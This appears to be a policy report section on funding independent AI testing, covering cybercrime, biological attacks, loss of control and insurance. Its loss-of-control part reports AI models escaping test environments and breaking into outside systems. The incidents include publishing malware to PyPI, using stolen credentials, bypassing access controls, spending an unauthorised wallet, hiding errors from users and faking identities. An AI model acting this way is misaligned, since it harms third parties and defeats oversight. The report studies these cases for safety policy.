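The world spends about $200 billion a year on computer security, 2,000 times the budget of the hypothetical $100 million testing body. Most of this money comes from organisations protecting themselves from losses, so the usual problem of harm falling on distant strangers is less severe than it would be for a pandemic. Testing could also prevent less of the harm. Most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and deceived staff, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, and organisations can deal with many of these without any knowledge of the latest model. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise find that AI does not yet enable attackers to break into well-maintained systems.

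Withholding a dangerous model may not delay public access to similar capabilities for long. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026, only three months after the release of Mythos Preview, the open model Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best closed models, which succeeded six or seven times in ten, but no one can withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

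All this makes a good case for spending public money on defence instead. Private spending is uneven, and Surnow expects small firms to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks because they can't afford the best protection. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying organisations have got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. The British government has committed £60 million to the first phase of a national defence system and £70 million to a centre that will look for vulnerabilities. For everyday fraud, programmes like these seem a better use of the next £10 million than more testing of AI models.

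The main argument for testing is that it can warn of losses before they occur. The FBI published its figures for 2025 in April 2026, up to 15 months after the crimes they describe. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that AISI's data suggest the hacking abilities of leading models now double about every four months. If that rate held for 15 months, models would become about 13 times as capable by AISI's measure, so a company that relied on annual loss figures would be preparing for criminals with much weaker tools than those now available. Defenders also have less time to react once a flaw becomes public. Surnow reports that the typical gap between disclosure and a working attack shrank from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

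Mythos Preview is an example of how testing can provide an early warning. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and eight days later British ministers wrote to businesses, citing government tests that had found it substantially better at hacking than earlier systems. No loss data could have supported that letter so soon. But most of the extra time to prepare came from Anthropic's own caution. It had already limited access to about fifty organisations, and Surnow reports that the effort uncovered more than 10,000 flaws within a month. The public testers added a warning to everyone outside that group, from a source with nothing to sell. Enrolment in the NCSC's free alert service rose 52% over the year, though the attack on Jaguar Land Rover may have contributed as much as any test.

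Anterola and colleagues' figure for the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year, or $186 million a day. If defenders who have been warned can avoid 5% of it, each extra day of warning is worth about $9 million. A $100 million testing body would then prevent enough harm to cover its budget if it gave defenders 11 more days of warning a year than they would otherwise have had, which seems achievable. If the extra harm is only a tenth as large, the body would have to provide 108 days, more than three times the 30 days of early access that the American government asks developers for. Whether the body is worth funding therefore depends on the guesses in the calculation, including the 5%.

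The case for testing is stronger for cyberattacks that have seldom or never happened. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. The best-known example, WannaCry, cost up to $10 billion by high estimates. They say the main obstacle to building such a worm is finding an "elite" exploit, which takes control of widely used software without anyone having to click on anything. Hacking tests can check directly whether a model can find one, whereas fraud statistics would show nothing until a worm was already spreading. Another study, summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, estimates that a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid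 has caused, so private defenders can learn very little about such an attack from existing loss data.

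## Losses that are seldom or never observed: biological attacks and loss of control

To work out what testing for biological attacks and loss of control is worth, a government has to estimate losses that nobody has seen. Biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly anything to compare a large one with, whereas a large attack on a power grid would resemble smaller attacks that engineers have already studied. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't readily stop it, produced a series of small incidents in 2026 but no large one.

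### One fatal attack in about forty years

Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. It also lists a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of fruit flies aimed at Californian crops and two attempts to send ricin by letter, none of which killed anyone.

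One fatal attack in forty years is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If fatal attacks happen at a steady rate, that record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with anything from one every 7 years to one every 1,600. No attack in that period killed thousands, but as in the earlier example of the developer, years without a loss provide little information about the risk. These forty rule out only a yearly chance above about 7%. If such an attack would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $70 billion a year.

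Practitioners attribute the rarity of biological attacks partly to motive. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who consider bioweapons poor weapons as well as difficult ones. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating their own side beforehand would reveal the plan. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those attacks easier too, so Olvera thinks it hasn't yet changed which weapons attackers choose.

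This is a good reason to doubt that a more helpful AI system leads directly to more attacks. It applies less to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, because that person would not see the lack of control as a drawback. Olvera accepts that new kinds of attackers could appear, and that automated laboratories could reduce the skill they need.

The other explanation is ability, about which experts disagree widely. Two of them estimated for Olvera how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, put it at 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a colleague working at night. If one capable person in a million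 attempted an attack each year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of an attempt would be 2% with 20,000 capable people and 0.005% with 50.

Because of this disagreement, it is worth testing whether an AI system can get users past the difficult step. Without that step, Montague's estimate would be about 1,000, so a system that got users past it would multiply the number of capable people by 14 or more. But no test of an AI system can measure how many of those people would want to use it.

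### Why biology has no numerical limit

Anterola and colleagues estimated how much extra cybercrime Mythos Preview could cause, but they could not complete the same calculation for biology. For cybercrime, there is at least some data on each part of the calculation (attempts, chance of success and harm per success). For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the chance of getting through every stage, and the harm is a hypothetical count of casualties. Experts can estimate all three numbers, but nobody will ever be able to check those estimates against outcomes.

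The harm is perhaps the best understood of the three, since natural epidemics show what a disease can do once it spreads. It is harder to estimate how likely somebody is to start one. Anterola and colleagues do this by dividing an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplying the probabilities of completing each.

Because the odds of each stage multiply, the effect of AI help depends on which stage it improves and by how much. Take a simplified attack with three stages and invented odds: 50% for planning, 1% for the laboratory work and 10% for the release. The chance of completing all three is 0.05%. An AI system that made planning certain to succeed would double that to 0.1%, while one that raised the odds for the laboratory work to 10% would multiply it by ten, to 0.5%. Alternative routes also help an attacker. With two independent ways to manage the release,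 each with a 10% chance, the odds for that stage would be 19%.

Existing tests concentrate on the stages of a biological attack where information is the main obstacle. Leading models already score at the top of the scale on questions about planning. Anterola and colleagues found no suitable test for the stage of releasing the organism.

Anthropic's trials of how much a model improves people's written laboratory plans are the nearest thing to a test of the whole process. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the doubling that the company had set in advance as a warning level. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the test and given less help than it could. A 2024 RAND exercise, using models of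 that time, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with AI and those made with the internet alone.

Anterola and colleagues think that the physical and hands-on stages still hold attackers back, but that laboratory robots and better design software are weakening those barriers. They therefore describe a limit that would take effect when simulations based on experts' estimates showed that AI help at those stages had passed a preset level, such as doubling an attacker's chances. The limit cannot yet be applied because nobody has collected the estimates. In the meantime, companies act on suspicion, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it treated GPT-5 as dangerous without definitive evidence.

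SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* gives a reason to expect this difficulty to last. A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, so testers can watch it succeed. In biology a person still has to do the physical work, and the danger grows gradually as the model's help improves. SecureBio wants evaluators to run standard tests in the same way on every model. It makes such tests, so it has an interest in their use, but the problem is real, since some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family only because they refuse more questions.

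### Break-ins during safety tests

There is more evidence on loss of control, mostly because developers started looking for it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's own systems were behind the attack.

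Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

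The most serious behaviour came from Claude Mythos 5, which wrote a malicious program and published it on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. To register an account it needed an email address, and it tried several ways to get money for a phone number before it found a free email service that worked. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the program. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, which kept the loss small. The victims had no connection with Anthropic or the exercise, and a larger loss could spread to strangers in the same way.

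Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and continued the attack, reaching several hundred rows of live data. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore prevent some losses of this kind quite cheaply.

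An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it worked out that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it kept attacking on most attempts. Its original decision to stop, which at first looked like evidence that newer models behave better, may therefore have been luck.

In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic's first search missed it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so a count based on victims' complaints would have missed them.

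In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to operational mistakes than to failures of the models' training, but by September it had changed its mind. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, yet making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless. It also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which matters more than the damage when deciding whether to fund tests.

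Government testing can go wrong in the same way. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. One agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The cost of a test should include containment, because an uncontained test can itself cause an external loss.

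In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. AISI's rate of unauthorised action was one in 12. The rates differ mostly because the testers used different models and tasks and were looking for different things. Neither rate is an estimate of how often such actions happen in ordinary use.

### The cases OpenAI published

OpenAI began regularly publishing cases of model misalignment with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026. It had published 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

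In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. A second AI system graded the work and did not consistently mark it down. Grades help determine what a model learns to do again, so failing to penalise this behaviour could make it more common.

In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. This happened in June, but OpenAI did not notice until September. The delay matters more than the sum, because a model doing something far more harmful might also have gone unnoticed for three months.

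In one case that involved neither money nor a break-in, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. In two other such cases, automated systems found their own ways to communicate with each other. Concealment and coordination would both make a large loss of control harder to stop, but Anthropic found neither in its four incidents.

These reports are a poor basis for statistics. OpenAI warned that they are not a full account and don't show how often misalignment occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but chose not to disclose it on the grounds that it was not a security incident. Fortune (2026) reports that no American law requires such disclosures, while the EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose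 models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the worst ones.

A catalogue of incidents can only be as complete as the companies' disclosures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's safety documents and three from OpenAI. The difference probably reflects how much detail each company publishes, but a reader could mistake it for a ranking of whose systems are worse.

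### From small incidents to large ones

Even a complete list of small incidents would be little help in estimating how often large ones happen. Suppose that 100 incidents a year cost at least $10,000 each. If every tenfold increase in cost makes incidents ten times rarer, one costing $10 billion or more will happen on average once in 10,000 years. If it makes them only about three times rarer, one will happen about every ten years. Telling these two patterns apart would take many mid-sized incidents, and so far there have been hardly any.

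The calculation also assumes that a disaster would be a bigger version of what has already happened. But it might require a combination of abilities that have so far mostly appeared separately, such as escaping a test environment, spreading to other machines and hiding from the people in charge. The 2026 incidents show that some of these are possible, which was much easier to dispute a year earlier, but they don't establish how likely the combination is.

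Insurers have the same problem because they normally set prices from past claims. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) identify the lack of historical data as the main obstacle to insuring AI risks. AI agents are too new to have an adequate claims history, and a history based on the incidents so far would contain almost nothing about the losses that matter most.

### Scenarios in place of claims

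When there are few or no past losses to measure, analysts can invent scenarios and estimate what they would cost. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on history leaves out the last two groups. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed scenarios, that insurance underwriters separately estimate each scenario's probability and cost, and that both repeat the exercise regularly. Each round moves some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

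For instance, if the kinds of disaster that have already happened have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, and underwriters estimate that four new scenarios would each add $1 billion a year, the total rises to $5 billion. Whoever writes a frightening scenario shouldn't also estimate its probability, so it is sensible to leave that to the underwriters. They may still be misled, because people often find a more detailed story more convincing, even though adding details can only make it less probable.

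The American government already collects estimates of losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. It set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of September 2001 to share extreme losses with insurers. Under the program, the Treasury asks insurers each year what they would lose in a hypothetical attack. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb packed with radioactive caesium in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. The 2026 scenario combines a fuel-laden cargo plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Insurers work out the property damage, lost business and injury claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

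Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and they argue that underwriters' discipline would discredit implausible scares as well as expose neglected dangers. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global, or could set off others, in ways that a scenario set at a specific address doesn't capture.

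The Treasury's exercise estimates how large the loss would be if an attack happened, but not how likely the attack is. In one modelled case, a release of radioactive material from nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. If the yearly chance of such a release were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $240 million, enough to justify a $100 million programme that removed most of the risk. At 0.01%, the expected loss would be $24 million, too little to justify the programme. The exercise also counts insured losses, whereas most losses from a pandemic would be uninsured. It would probably be more useful for choosing which tests to build than for setting the budget.

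### Asking experts for the odds

The usual way to get the probabilities is to ask a panel of specialists, show them one another's reasoning and let them revise their answers. For biology, Anterola and colleagues want such panels to include people who know how weapons programmes work and people who run defences, as well as those who understand the tests.

The method used to combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. If five experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 2.2%. The expected loss is $1 billion a year using the median and $22 billion using the average. Organisers can check the panel's forecasts on questions that will be settled sooner, such as how well next year's models will score on a laboratory test. Experts who do well on these questions are more credible about AI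 progress, but not necessarily about terrorists' behaviour.

### Checking a test when nothing happens

Tests are the remaining substitute for a record of past losses, and the only one that examines the AI system itself. They are most useful when no earlier losses give warning. A bank that sees fraud rising can respond without a test, whereas an engineered pandemic might give no clear sign before it begins. But testers would also need a record of such losses to find out whether their tests work.

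Suppose a test flags ten models as dangerous, their developers add safeguards, and no attack follows. The lack of an attack doesn't show whether the test was right and the safeguards worked, or all ten alarms were false. A passed test is no easier to check, because years might go by before anyone tries to exploit a dangerous model. Tests of fraud protections have less of this problem, since criminals soon reveal which protections fail.

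Testers can still check parts of the argument. They can measure whether a model helps volunteers with harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as dangerous work. They can also try a test on a model they know is bad. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack and ran it on a model it had deliberately trained to cheat, which carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models it tested did. So the test can detect at least one kind of bad model. But one of the eight, Mythos 5, had already broken into real systems under other conditions.

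In a different simulation, based on the exercises that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic is unsure how realistic this is, because in every run with severe harm the model believed, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. Because Anthropic designed the simulation after the incidents, it shows that testers can learn to detect a failure they have already seen, which is useful, but not that they can predict the next one.

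Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even with a realistic test. A model that does nothing harmful in 150 runs could still behave harmfully in up to 2% of runs. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million runs with no harmful behaviour.

Unproven tests can still be useful, but these doubts strengthen the case for paying to check them. A hypothetical testing programme costs $100 million a year and prevents $250 million of expected harm if its tests are good, or $25 million if they are poor. If the two are equally likely, it prevents $137.5 million on average, which is $37.5 million more than it costs. If the government could find out which kind of tests it had, it would keep the programme only when they were good, and the average net gain would double to $75 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $37.5 million a year for that knowledge, more than a third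 of the programme's cost. A single developer would have less reason to pay for it, as with the tests themselves.

### Four kinds of loss compared

| | Frequency | Visibility | Traceability to an AI system | Who bears the loss | What it implies for public funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybercrime (break-ins and ransom demands) | Constant, though the worst kinds of attack have no precedent | Fairly good for ransom demands, worse for stolen data | Possible if attackers use a developer's own service, rare with open models | Businesses, public bodies and their customers | Pay for defence first. Tests add early warning, above all of unprecedented attacks. |
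| Fraud | Constant | Victims notice missing money, but many never report it | Very poor, because victims seldom know whether AI played a part | Mostly individuals and firms, each losing too little to sue a developer | Weak case for more tests. Policing and faster freezing of stolen funds come first. |
| Biological attacks | One fatal attack since the 1980s and none that killed thousands | A large attack would be obvious, but failed preparations may stay hidden | Uncertain, since AI advice leaves no mark on a disease | The public, possibly worldwide | Strong case for public tests, which draw on government secrets and mainly protect strangers. Part of the money should go on checking the tests. |
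| Loss of control | Small incidents now recur, with no large one so far | Poor, since developers and victims may notice late or never | Good when the developer keeps records and searches them | So far mostly outside organisations, in a disaster potentially everyone | Good case for independent tests and a shared record of incidents. Developers can pay to contain their own experiments. |

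## Whether liability, insurance or industry fees could pay instead

Even if independent tests of AI systems are worth their cost, taxpayers don't have to pay for them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025. That is about $100 million, the budget of the hypothetical testing body, every three days. Other dangerous industries pay for much of their own safety checking through insurance premiums, shared liability or fees. Some of these arrangements have worked well. Others have failed, in some cases because companies were allowed to pick their own inspectors.

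### When insurers paid for the tests

In 1894, American fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment because they had to pay whenever bad wiring burned down a building. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark now appears on billions of products, as Weil recounts in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. American deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers part of the credit, though better roads and medical care also helped.

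No single driver would pay for a crash test, but insurers that cover millions of drivers save money when people buy safer cars. Because crashes are common, insurers could also learn fairly quickly whether a safety rating was useful. Almost every state requires drivers to carry insurance, so injured people usually have someone to claim from. AI losses, by contrast, tend to be either hard to trace to a model, as with fraud, or rare, as with biological attacks.

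Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a strict tester. AI customers have less reason to insist on one, since much of the danger is to strangers.

### Trout's conditions for insurance to reduce harm

Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites one study that found strong evidence of it in car insurance, and another in which drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance reduces harm overall only if

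harm that insurers prevent > harm that carelessness adds.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks and would probably gain if developers had to buy insurance. Trout finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

Trout argues that insurance can help most where companies would otherwise take far too little care. Trout thinks this is true of catastrophic AI risks, because developers are racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research, and young companies tend to be overconfident. The judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, mattered less than Trout expected. Commercial insurers cover a single company for at most about $20 billion, while companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have net assets in the hundreds of billions. An insurer could add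 little to what these companies can already pay, so it would mainly help by scrutinizing them.

Four further conditions affect how much effort insurers put into preventing losses.

| Condition | When insurers prevent more harm | How AI compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | A few large companies, whose premiums repay the cost of inspecting them | Good, since only a few developers build the most advanced systems |
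| Risk | Accidents large enough to threaten the insurer, with a clear cause and a prompt claim | Mixed, since the losses could be huge but the technology changes quickly and criminals cause some of the harm |
| Insurer | A specialist, ideally a mutual (an insurer that its customers own) | Poor so far, because developers have not formed a mutual |
| Market | One dominant insurer, which keeps the benefit of its own safety research | Poor so far, because start-ups and general insurers compete to sell small policies |

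Trout therefore proposes a law that would require only the leading developers to insure against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover and could not buy it from an insurer that it owned itself. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout on policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to offer little or nothing much above $500 million. If a $2 billion policy cost 10%, each developer would pay $200 million a year, twice the budget of the hypothetical testing body. To address the shortage of cover, Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly. The government would threaten to make existing insurers pool their money to provide the cover if the developers did not.

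The main precedent is nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums based on the results. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price the risk of a disaster from very little historical data, though reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

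Even a $2 billion policy would cover only a small share of the losses from the largest disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its insurer would expect to pay out $20 million a year. A test that halved the chance would save society $500 million a year but the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer would not pay $30 million for it. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, the same test would save the insurer just $1 million. Trout expects insurers to do more than these figures suggest, because a single huge claim could ruin them and regulators make them hold capital against it. But once the claim reaches $2 billion, any further harm costs the insurer nothing. Weil, who also favours compulsory insurance, accepts that for the most extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

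### What happened with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them, much faster than a government could write rules.

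The cyber insurance market grew, but it did little to improve security. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so companies got no discount for better security. A surge of ransom claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers.

Trout is more hopeful about the same market. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Insurers have since begun scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password.

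Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can make money by estimating its customers' average risk without knowing which of them are careful. Trout argues that even crude premiums help, because they rise as a company expands, which discourages reckless growth. That would be a benefit, but such premiums give no developer a reason to pay for a test.

Liability insurance can discourage people from looking for problems. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because written findings might help victims prove the company was negligent. A safety test also produces written findings, so unless the law requires disclosure, an insurer might prefer that a developer not commission one.

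Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require tests, audits and incident reports in advance. They point out that Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cybersecurity incidents, a decade after the Washington meeting. Their argument strongly supports requiring tests but doesn't settle who should pay for them.

### Insurers back away from AI

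By late 2025, large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry issued optional exclusions for generative AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

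Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI might not do so. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Some cyber insurers have promised to cover attacks that involve AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

AI developers already face a severe shortage of insurance. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own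 funds.

Insurers are reluctant mainly because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's mistake. Insurers normally protect themselves by covering many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. That is difficult with AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

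That document is the most detailed plan for building an AI insurance market. Its contributors include people from insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim. It says AI insurance policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on incident records, safety standards and catastrophe models. Several of these are public goods, and the plan calls for governments to supply some of them. For the worst risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, or government support. A government that waited for insurers to fund testing might therefore wait until 2030 and still be responsible for the largest losses.

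### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

Legislators faced a similar shortage of insurance in the early days of nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much the industry could owe after an accident. Under the Act's present form, the operator's own insurance pays first. If that runs out, the owner of every licensed reactor in the country has to contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. As of 2024 this arrangement could raise roughly $16 billion for one accident, about a thousandth of the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

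Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier developers would owe more, under a formula based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

Suppose five developers each own $50 billion, and each has a 1% chance every year of causing a $100 billion disaster. At present, each expects to pay $500 million a year, and victims bear the other half of the damage. Under Friedman's scheme with equal shares, the developer at fault would still pay $50 billion, and the other four would pay $12.5 billion each. A test that halved every developer's risk would then save the five a combined $2.5 billion a year, twice what it would save them at present. They would have more reason to fund such tests together, and to object if one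 of them was reckless.

The scheme need not make the responsible developer more careless, because the other developers start paying only after it has spent everything it has. Friedman worries that this rule could bankrupt a company close to a safety breakthrough, and considers starting the payments earlier, which would bring back some moral hazard.

Friedman's scheme shares out damages only after a court has found somebody liable, so it doesn't cover losses that nobody can trace to a liable party. The five in the example also couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, since together they own only $250 billion.

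Weil would also have courts punish near misses. If a developer's carelessness led an escaped model to do $1 million of damage, and had a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the developer might owe an extra $1 billion. Developers would then pay for the risk of a rare disaster before one happened. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that courts would guess at these probabilities inconsistently, that the damages might be unconstitutional, and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety.

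Recent legislation has not moved towards stricter liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that California's 2025 law on advanced AI dropped an earlier bill's focus on liability for harm and limited penalties to $1 million. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. In a post from the Institute for Law & AI, a self-described optimist about liability concedes that it is a poor way to fund public goods such as safety research.

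### Fees, and who controls the money

A developer could simply hire an outside tester, but other industries show how lenient a tester can become when it depends on its clients. Before the financial crisis of 2008, companies selling securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for the most generous rating. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Similar problems could arise in AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and that disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. (Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation.)

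*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several ways to break this link, including levies on the industry and funds that a regulator manages, but finds little evidence on which works best. One of the few good experiments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors passed far fewer factories that were breaking the pollution limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment, but it does suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the company is worth trying.

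#### The drug industry's experience

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell new medicines. In return, the FDA aims to meet deadlines for its reviews, and Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that by 2018 the fees covered about 80% of the salaries of staff who review new drugs. Reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017. The fees don't explain the whole drop, because they began nine years into that period.

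The deadlines may have weakened safety review. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that medicines approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. AI developers would probably want deadlines too, because a long test delays their sales. But a drug company cannot choose a more lenient reviewer, because the FDA is the only one. A fee-funded AI tester could also be the only one, without promising the industry a deadline.

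#### A fund for AI testing

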